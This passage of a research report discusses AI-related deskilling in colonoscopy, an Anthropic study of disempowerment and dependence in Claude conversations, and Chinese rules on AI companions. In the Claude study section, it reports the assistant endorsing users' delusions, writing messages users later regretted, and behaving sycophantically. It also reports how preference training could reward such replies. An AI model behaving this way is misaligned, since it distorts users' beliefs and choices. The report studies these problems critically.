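| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points. If the patients in the two periods were alike, about one in 17 people examined without AI had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. The 95% interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true figure could be from about one patient in 60 to one in 10.

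Budzyń and colleagues also report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of finding none. Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds after the tool arrived were 0.69 times the odds before (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The study gives no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations both before and after the tool was introduced, and six cancers before compared with eight after. But these numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

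Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when a detection tool was on. A habit of looking around less would resemble the cockpit experiments, in which participants checked reliable machines less, except that the doctors' habit would have persisted on days when the machine was off. It would also differ from forgetting what an adenoma looks like, which seems very unlikely after 27 years of practice and three months of AI use.

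### Other explanations for the fall

The patients changed at about the same time as the clinics began using AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists who had symptoms or previous growths. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it.

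Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patient's sex, whether the patient was 60 or older, whether there were alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and which doctor did the examination. They also considered sedation, bowel preparation, the clinic and the doctor's experience, but left these out of the final model because none clearly predicted detection. The adjustment made almost no difference to the result. However, it put patients of 61 and 80 in the same age group, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary of the study, thinks some differences between the patients probably remain.

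The results with the tool on give this some support. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points on average. If these doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect them to do at least as well with AI as they had before they started using it. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, three points lower than before, although that difference could be chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully even with the tool on, so that it made up for only part of the loss.

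Budzyń and colleagues note that comparing only the days with and without AI would show a gain of three percentage points from the tool, although both rates were lower than before routine AI use. They suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated AI's benefits in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had.

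Workload is another possible explanation, and the study did not adjust for it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that tired or hurried doctors may miss more growths. But those figures count only diagnostic examinations. The extra ones took up time previously spent on screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

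A busy day doesn't necessarily make unaided doctors worse, either. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 examinations in Montreal, found that doctors without AI had a similar detection rate with their first three patients of the day (39.4%) and with later patients (40.9%). With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% to 39.9%. But changes within a day are weak evidence about the effect of several busy months. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

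A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the "before" period was unusually good by chance. Detection rates fell most at the Polish clinics that started with the highest rates, including a drop of 12.1 points from 39.7% at one clinic, and chance would produce some of that pattern. But chance should also have raised the rates at clinics that started low, and rates fell at all four clinics. The decline was less even among the doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, so the five women accounted for most of the overall decline.

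The short periods helped because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in six months for unrelated reasons. But each period was a single stretch of time in a different season. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation among the remaining possible explanations. The study did not adjust for it, or for any other changes to the clinics' routines when the tool arrived. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as "hypothesis-generating".

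### Three years in Yokohama

A larger and longer Japanese study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had put AI tools in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally, but not randomly, between rooms with and without them. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

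Okumura and colleagues started with 18,962 patients and excluded about 70% of them, including people with known growths and those examined by novices. They then paired similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 2,356 in each group. In an earlier report from the same team, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) explain that they matched patients on age, sex, the reason for the examination and how clean the bowel was. Doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of patients examined with AI and 32.4% of those examined without it.

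To look for deskilling, the team kept a running score of how doctors performed against a set standard in the rooms without AI, and checked it every 50 examinations. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived kept improving without it, while those who had started below that rate showed no significant change.

The second result is less conclusive than it sounds. Misawa and colleagues report that the weaker doctors' scores stayed between the limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance, so the test didn't show whether their performance was acceptable. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the findings but noted that they came from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI tool.

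The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the tool. If practice and training raised the unaided detection rate by six points and reliance on AI lowered it by four, the study would show an improvement of two points.

### The letters about missed cancers

In February 2026 the journal *Endoscopy* published Henry and East's letter about this study. They accepted that detection had held up without AI, but noted that doctors had found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without it. They suggested that the tool might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

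In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team confirmed the difference but said the numbers were small. They counted 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and the team thought an AI tool would make little difference to whether doctors saw something so large. They concluded that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

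The high-grade adenomas are a weak basis for Henry and East's argument. The groups were the same size, so 79 against 72 is hardly a difference. The rates in the reply, 4.6% and 3.0%, look further apart, but they seem to be shares of all the growths found, and doctors with AI found more small ones. The cancers are harder to dismiss. If the team is right that an unmeasured difference between patients explains them, that also weakens its own study, because the mix of patients in the rooms without AI could have changed over the three years.

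### After the tool is gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether, which neither study above shows. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using an AI tool, while using it, and after giving it up. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

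| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but almost none of the gain remained in the last phase once the team adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Their unadjusted rate stayed higher mostly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed in any phase, but the results don't rule out a loss of about five percentage points. The measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which may be the ones that doctors in Poland were missing.

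The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the tool in the first place. They had to switch it on themselves, it did not improve their results, and some of the doctors in the study found its alert sound disturbing. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found that those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the tool. If Polish doctors are similar, it is surprising that a group with 27 years' experience came to rely on AI within three months.

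### What could reconcile the studies

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors might search less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once they no longer have it at all. That would explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ, but not why the Polish and Yokohama results differ, since the Yokohama doctors also worked both with and without AI throughout.

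Doctors' detection rates may have dipped in the first few months and later recovered, which would fit all three studies. The Polish result may instead have come mostly from the change in patients, which would fit them too. Doctors in Yokohama may also have lost some skill that their general improvement concealed, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. On this evidence, a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors seems unlikely, but a temporary lapse is quite plausible.

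To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to randomise the doctors. For a year or more, half would use the AI tool and half would work without it. During that time, the AI group would examine some randomly chosen patients without the tool, so that its unaided detection rate could be compared with the other group's. Changes in season, screening policy or patients would affect both groups alike, as would ordinary improvement. If the AI group's unaided rate fell behind early and then caught up, the dip was temporary. If a gap remained at the end, researchers could take the tool away and see whether the gap closed.

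By our calculation, such a trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would need more to allow for differences between doctors. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many examinations.

### Keeping the skill

The usual advice is to practise regularly without the tool. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. They don't regard every change in skill as harmful, since doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing the whole bowel wall. Barkun and colleagues suggest that doctors early in their careers should train both with and without AI.

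Nobody has shown that regular practice without AI preserves doctors' detection skills in colonoscopy. The Polish doctors were doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate without it still fell. If AI caused the fall, this much practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice may work better when doctors also find out what they missed, but none of these studies tested that.

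The evidence that skills fade without practice is stronger for longer periods. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This supports keeping up some practice but doesn't show how much doctors need.

Official guidance rests mostly on expert opinion. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the European endoscopy society's position that clinics should monitor detection rates before, during and after introducing AI, and consider removing it if results get worse. Mori, who worked on the Polish, Japanese and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

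An AI tool is easiest to give up when a clinic gains little from it. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried one for three months, found no significant difference in detection, and did not keep it. A clinic whose doctors detect much more with AI has more to lose by switching it off, so it has more reason to know how well they would detect without it.

A doctor who finds adenomas in 28% of patients over the long run could, by chance, find them in anywhere from about 19% to 37% of a particular group of 100 patients. A clinic monitoring its doctors would therefore have to combine several doctors' results, or wait years, to reliably detect a six-point fall.

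## Dependence in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Nobody records how often people make good decisions about a marriage or a career, so researchers who want to know whether AI weakens people's judgement in these decisions have to look for signs in what people type. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service, sampled at random from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic owned the models and could change or withdraw them. Users were allowed to talk to Claude and could ignore its replies.

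### Rating conversations that no researcher read

The researchers used AI models to study private conversations without reading them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that had little relevance to the study, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left about 110,000 conversations (7.35%). The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on seven scales and described what the user and the AI had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers saw only these summaries and the percentages.

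To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations that users had chosen to share with Anthropic. Of the 350 ratings, Opus's matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a rater who wrote "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". A separate check found that Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

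Fifty conversations are also too few to test how well Opus identifies rare events. It rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the 110,000 conversations it read, about half of the 1,140 would be false positives. The check would probably not have detected such an error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

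### Beliefs, values and actions

The study's central idea is situational disempowerment. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Values here are lasting principles, not passing preferences. Bad circumstances alone don't make someone disempowered in this sense. A patient with a life-threatening illness can still understand the diagnosis and choose a treatment by their own values. Wealth doesn't prevent disempowerment either, since a millionaire may be deceived about important matters.

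Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might leave their facts correct but pressure them to put economic needs above the environment, which is not what they believe. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, ask the AI to write their public comment, which fails to express their position. The same would apply if the AI turned a supporter of the development against it.

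This definition covers some ordinary mistakes. Anyone who accepted a wrong answer from Shaw and Nave's chatbot was slightly disempowered. But a woman who can't get through a morning without a chatbot is not disempowered if the chatbot is accurate and her choices reflect her values. The researchers treat dependence as one of four "amplifying factors" that may make disempowerment more likely, rather than as part of the definition. The other three are attachment to the AI, treating it as an authority, and being in a vulnerable state such as a crisis.

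A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health, and so could disempower the patient, whether or not they ever do.

### Lost skills and the GPS example

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. They say someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost no power.

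The example holds only while GPS works. A sailor with a receiver knows her position better than one with a sextant, and she still chooses where to sail. But if the signal fails out of sight of land, she no longer knows where she is and can't reliably get where she wants to go. By the researchers' definition she becomes disempowered at that moment, although she lost the skill to navigate without GPS years earlier. A false reading could be worse than none, because she can't check it against the stars and so wouldn't notice the error.

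So the claim is right about disempowerment, which concerns what happens to people, but it leaves out the risk they face beforehand. On Emerson's account, the sailor became more dependent when her alternative disappeared, even if the signal never fails. She may own the receiver, but the US government runs the satellites. This is still a good arrangement for most sailors, though it would be a worse one for a sailor whose signal often failed.

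GPS is also an unusually easy case, because a ship's position has a right answer and few sailors mind how they get it. Someone who hands over every decision about their marriage may lose practice at working out what they want, which no instrument can measure for them. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 Claude users and interviewed some of them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), the skills people most often said had got worse were writing code by hand (19%) and thinking independently (16%). Writing code by hand may be like navigating by the stars, but people need to think independently for all three parts of Sharma and colleagues' definition. These results are self-reported, and nobody tested how well people performed without AI.

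Similarly, the researchers consider deference disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions the person's values don't support. Children rightly defer to their parents, for example, and some adults choose relationships in which someone else takes charge. This view is reasonable, and it fits the earlier case of the patient who can't read an X-ray.

But the ratings can't follow the definition here, because Opus had no information about what happened to users afterward. The ratings had to rely on signs of deferring, such as a user repeatedly asking what to do and accepting the answer. Someone who hands over their decisions and never regrets it could therefore get the same rating as someone who regrets it within a week.

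### How common the warning signs were

The severe rates below come from *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. We calculated the last column from the number of conversations in each category.

| What Opus rated | A severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
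| Potential for distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Potential for distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 1 in 50 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 360 |
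| Dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 390 |
| Authority | The user treats the AI as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 2,800 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Of the first three types, potential for distorted actions was the rarest at the severe level but the most common once moderate cases are included. This is probably because a severe rating requires many decisions across different areas of life, which few single conversations cover. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the sample.

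To rate dependency, Opus had to consider what happens to the user when the AI is unavailable, which is the right question on Emerson's account. Its instructions sensibly excluded long conversations and heavy use as evidence, but as a result the figure of 1 in 2,500 mostly covers people who tell Claude they can't manage without it. The catering firm's manager would paste in a letter to Hamburg, copy the German translation and leave. That conversation wouldn't show that nobody at the firm could write the letter in German. The study therefore probably misses most dependence on AI for everyday work.

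The figure is also a share of conversations, not people. Someone who starts ten conversations a day could account for 70 of that week's conversations and mention their dependence in one or none.

Conversations with more severe amplifying factors were also more likely to have potential for disempowerment. However, the same model made both ratings from the same text, so a message such as "I can't think for myself, tell me what to do" could raise several ratings at once. The correlation therefore does not establish that dependence leads people to hand over their judgement.

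### What dependent conversations looked like

The descriptions of these conversations come from model-written summaries, and the phrases in them are illustrative, not exact quotations. In one group of severe cases, people consulted Claude about their health, legal problems, children and work across 40 to more than 300 exchanges. They asked it what to do at almost every step, including whether to shower or eat first. Some said therapy had not helped in six years or that their families would be no use. They also worried about reaching their message limit. Anthropic sets that limit, so the company could interrupt help that these users felt unable to do without.

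Others repeatedly sought reassurance. They asked the same question in slightly different words, promised to stop and then asked again. Claude often pointed out the pattern, and users often agreed that it was compulsive, but they kept asking. The most serious cases were people in suicidal crises who refused to contact a helpline or anyone they knew. Sharma and colleagues say that immediate safety should come before empowerment in such cases.

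About a quarter of the users in moderately or severely dependent conversations seemed to have no other support, or had rejected the support available to them. Most had some support and used Claude to fill the gaps, and a smaller group had plenty.

Users who were attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept memory files and celebrated anniversaries to continue the relationship from one conversation to the next, much as some GPT-4o users did. Unlike the month-long trials, the study can't show what made these people attached.

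### Messages that users regretted

The researchers also looked for signs that people had been harmed. In about 1 conversation in 5,600, users appeared to have acted against their values. Typically, they had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude wrote, and had come back upset. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some reported that the other person had blocked them or that the quarrel had got worse.

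Regret is an imperfect sign of inauthenticity. People regret messages they wrote themselves, and a break-up message can express someone's values exactly and still leave them in tears. Opus could also detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than the count.

In about 1 conversation in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement. For example, they took glitches and coincidences as proof that somebody was watching them, and Claude agreed emphatically, with words such as "CONFIRMED". Usually the user proposed the belief, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. Some users acted on their beliefs by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret, presumably because they still held the belief.

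### Approval from users

Claude.ai users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 560,000 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in about 80% of them, and in a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

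This doesn't show that people preferred a distorting reply to a better one, because nobody offered them a better one. People who ask for advice about their love lives may also give higher ratings than people whose code won't run. The same pattern held across topics, which counts against that explanation. But people still asking for advice after a hundred messages are probably the ones who enjoy getting it, whatever the topic.

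Approval fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values. That result is less informative than it seems, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret, and people rarely give a thumbs-up to something they regret. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, which is more worrying because a company that relied on ratings would miss this harm.

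### How training could reward dependence

Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a message to his sister after a quarrel. One reply gives him a finished message, and another asks what he wants her to understand. He gives the first a thumbs-up because it is what he asked for.

Developers often use many such judgements to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like. They then adjust the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. If most users judge as this man did, the assistant will write the whole message more readily. He will get less practice at finding his own words and will be more likely to ask again. The data will already include his thumbs-up if he regrets the message a week later.

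Sharma and colleagues argue that ratings like these could create a bad incentive if developers trained on them, but they don't show that this has happened. They note that companies now also train models on other material, including examples based on written principles. They did test one part of their argument, using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

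The researchers created 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply with the highest preference-model score from increasingly large sets of these replies. If the preference model penalised disempowering replies, their share of the picks should have fallen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. Selecting by the model's scores therefore gave users little protection from disempowering replies, but it also didn't strongly favour them, as the thumbs-up ratings had suggested it would.

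The replies in this test were not always clearly harmful. In one conversation, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the AI to "just decide for me". The researchers compare two replies, both of which recommend eating and then going back to the report. The one they class as disempowering phrases this as orders, and the preference model gave it 0.838. The other adds that the user knows their own body and work best, and it scored −0.139. Telling a hungry person to eat is unlikely to conflict with their values, and asking them another question may be unhelpful.

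The researchers acknowledge that the model they used to classify replies sometimes classified identical advice differently depending on whether the AI had added something like "but you know best". An assistant trained to score well on that classifier might add the phrase and still make people's decisions for them.

### When people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the approval ratings could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Another of their test conversations makes this easy to believe. A divorcing father, whose daughter has screamed at him and is now crying in her room, says he needs to know what to do that night. People have always called a friend or a parent at such moments, and they don't want to hear that only they can decide. If he is still glad of the advice a month later, it is hard to say that his thumbs-up was a mistake.

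However, people can come to want this because they are dependent. Someone who has not made a difficult decision alone for a year may well sincerely prefer to be told what to do. Emerson described weaker parties adjusting their values so that giving way hurts less, and a wish to defer could be an example. A developer could learn more by asking people to rate the same advice again a month later and training on the second rating. That rating would at least account for the messages people regretted, but it could still reflect dependence in people whose values had shifted in the meantime.

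Anthropic has since tried training Claude to follow written principles instead of training it on users' approval. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people wanted personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained new models on artificial conversations about relationships, and another copy of Claude graded the replies against its written principles. In a test using real conversations in which earlier models had flattered people, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else changed between the two models.

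Reducing flattery does not necessarily reduce dependence. An assistant that bluntly tells the man to apologise to his sister flatters him less but decides for him just as much. Anthropic similarly observes that users in the 1.5 million conversations were mostly not passively manipulated, since they asked for the verdicts and scripts that Claude gave them.

### One company's users, one conversation at a time

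Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic. The company also owned the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic did publish findings that embarrass it, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that other developers could use them. But the headline rates depend heavily on how "severe" is defined. The potential for distorted actions appears in 1 in 6,000 conversations by one cut-off and 1 in 110 by another. Claude's users do a lot of programming, so a companion app would probably show much more attachment.

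Studying conversations one at a time is a more serious limitation, because dependence usually develops over months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a system that only gives advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Checking that no single answer can do much harm would not detect this. For example, someone rating just one of the catering manager's conversations with the translator would not have seen that she was checking fewer leaflets each month.

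Anthropic's later survey followed users over six months. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), another Chinese report, 2,192 users took part in March 2026 and 624 of them answered again six months later. Their average rating of their own competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12. 凤凰网 reports that the decline was unrelated to how much they used Claude, and that people who had increased their use felt slightly more competent. This is some evidence against the idea that ability declines with every extra hour spent with a chatbot. But fewer than a third of the original group returned, and feeling competent is different from performing well without help. In March, 69% had said they could easily go a day without AI, but the survey did not test this.

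The study also found that the share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but the increase took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that different people had started rating conversations.

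They also suggest that better models gave users fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations would have become a larger share of those that people rated. Consistent with this, the share of thumbs-up rose from 76% to 84% over the period, and software made up less and less of the feedback. But the potential for disempowerment also rose within the riskiest topics, such as mental health and personal relationships, and a shift away from software can't explain that rise.

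## Laws and developers' guidelines on dependence

A company that studies how people depend on its chatbot can decide for itself what to do about the results, though governments have begun to limit that freedom. Developers have also published guidelines on how their own models should behave. These laws and guidelines affect how companies run AI systems and how people use them, but they don't change who owns the models.

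### China's rules for companion services

China regulates emotional dependence directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). It and four other government bodies adopted the final version, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style, and that offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction, such as comfort or companionship.

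China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services forbid providers to cater to users so excessively that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their relationships with other people suffer. The rule targets the kind of flattery that training on users' approval could encourage. In City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), harm to relationships is part of the offence, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rule the same way. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats that harm as a separate ground.

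The difference would matter to a widower who talks to an AI companion all day because he has nobody else. On Emerson's account, having so few alternatives makes him more dependent than most users. But he has few relationships for the provider to damage, so on the stricter reading the prohibition might not protect him.

Providers also must not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact or induce dependence. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggested that a company without such a goal can still make users dependent just by trying to please them.

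Providers must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up, when they notice signs of over-dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user to watch the time. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not try to prolong the conversation, for example by pleading with the user to stay.

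### What survived from the draft

The government changed the draft considerably before adopting it. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours of continuous use | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Over-dependence | Providers assess how dependent users are, and remind them that the replies come from an AI | The reminder remains, without the explicit duty to assess |
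| Threats of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts them, with no required human takeover |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other covered services need a guardian's consent for under-14s |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
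| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any use of interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Users' records | A right to delete | A right to copy or delete |
| Work, education and research tools | No specific exclusion | Excluded if they involve no sustained emotional interaction |

The two-hour reminder remains in a milder form. Latham & Watkins lists it among the duties triggered when a user shows signs of dependence, but in the full text it applies to anyone who uses a service continuously for two hours.

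It would still miss a lot of dependence. The woman who told a chatbot about her family for twenty minutes a day would never see the reminder. The pop-up about AI may not help either, because many attached users already know they are talking to an AI. A law professor quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) recommends telling people "This is a machine, not a real person" when they begin to confuse the two. That may help people who are confused, but Rae knew that Barry was a chatbot when she gave up sleep to save him.

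The final text drops the duty to assess dependence. Companies therefore don't have to analyse intimate conversations to look for it, but a company that would rather not find dependence can look less hard. Providers must still be able to warn of over-dependence, so they can't ignore it altogether. They must also file a safety assessment when they launch a service and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. But as Just Security points out, the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so a regulator would have to infer it from figures such as how long people use the service.

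The case for removing the human takeover is clearer. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. They also correctly predicted that the government might soften the rule on training data, because nearly all Chinese AI companies train their models on user conversations.

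### Children, records and closures

The government became stricter about minors. Xinhua describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not talk to real people. The final rules ban providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, even with a parent's consent. Providers must also have a mode for minors with optional time limits and regular reminders of reality, and must let guardians block particular characters, limit spending and see a summary of how the child uses the service.

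These protections depend on identifying which users are children. Just Security looked at ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang, whose privacy policy in July said only that it "may" verify age. Chinese apps can check a national ID or phone number, but a child can register with a parent's. In its mode for minors, Maoxiang reportedly offers only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. This excludes virtual girlfriends, but a child can also become dependent on a homework helper.

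Users' right to copy their records could make it a little easier to move to another service, though a new companion may still seem unfamiliar. The Measures also require providers to respect property rights in data, the only property rights mentioned. The Measures give users no claim to the model that produced the conversations.

When a provider closes a service, it has to tell users beforehand or, if that is impossible, publish a notice promptly. The Measures set no minimum notice period and do not require the provider to help users find a replacement. The draft also mentioned taking individual functions offline, but the final article mentions only ending the service. A company that retired one model but kept the service running, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, might therefore have no duty under that article to warn users.

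The rules soon led apps to shut down user-built characters. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. According to Just Security, both shut down their user-built characters on 15 July, ten days after announcing it, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Some parents were relieved. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years and had come to see as a lover.

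The Measures still allow adults to have AI companions, so they did not require these closures. But it was unclear which features counted as sustained emotional interaction, and the companies chose to remove the characters and keep their general assistants. Rules meant to protect people from dependence led companies to cut off people who were already dependent, with even less notice than GPT-4o's users had. A transition period for existing users would have reduced that harm. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, and smaller companion apps stayed open, so some people probably moved to services with weaker safeguards.

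The fines are too small to explain the companies' caution. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. They can also order it to stop providing the service, which would cost ByteDance far more.

American states have mostly focused on children and suicide. California requires break reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. From January 2027, Oregon and Washington will restrict some manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as messages in which an AI companion acts as if the user is abandoning it. Just Security found no American statute comparable to China's general ban on making adults dependent.

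### Work, education and research tools

The exclusion in the last row of the table leaves most cognitive reliance outside China's rules. The catering firm's translator offers no emotional interaction, so its provider would not have to warn the manager if she stopped reading the safety leaflets. The same applies to a chatbot that gives students the answers to their maths exercises, like the one that lowered exam results in the Turkish trial.

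The survey of Chinese minors also found cognitive reliance. According to Just Security, more than 20% of them tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, about the same share as preferred talking to AI over talking to people. If the survey justified rules on relying on AI for conversation, it was also a reason to consider rules on cognitive reliance.

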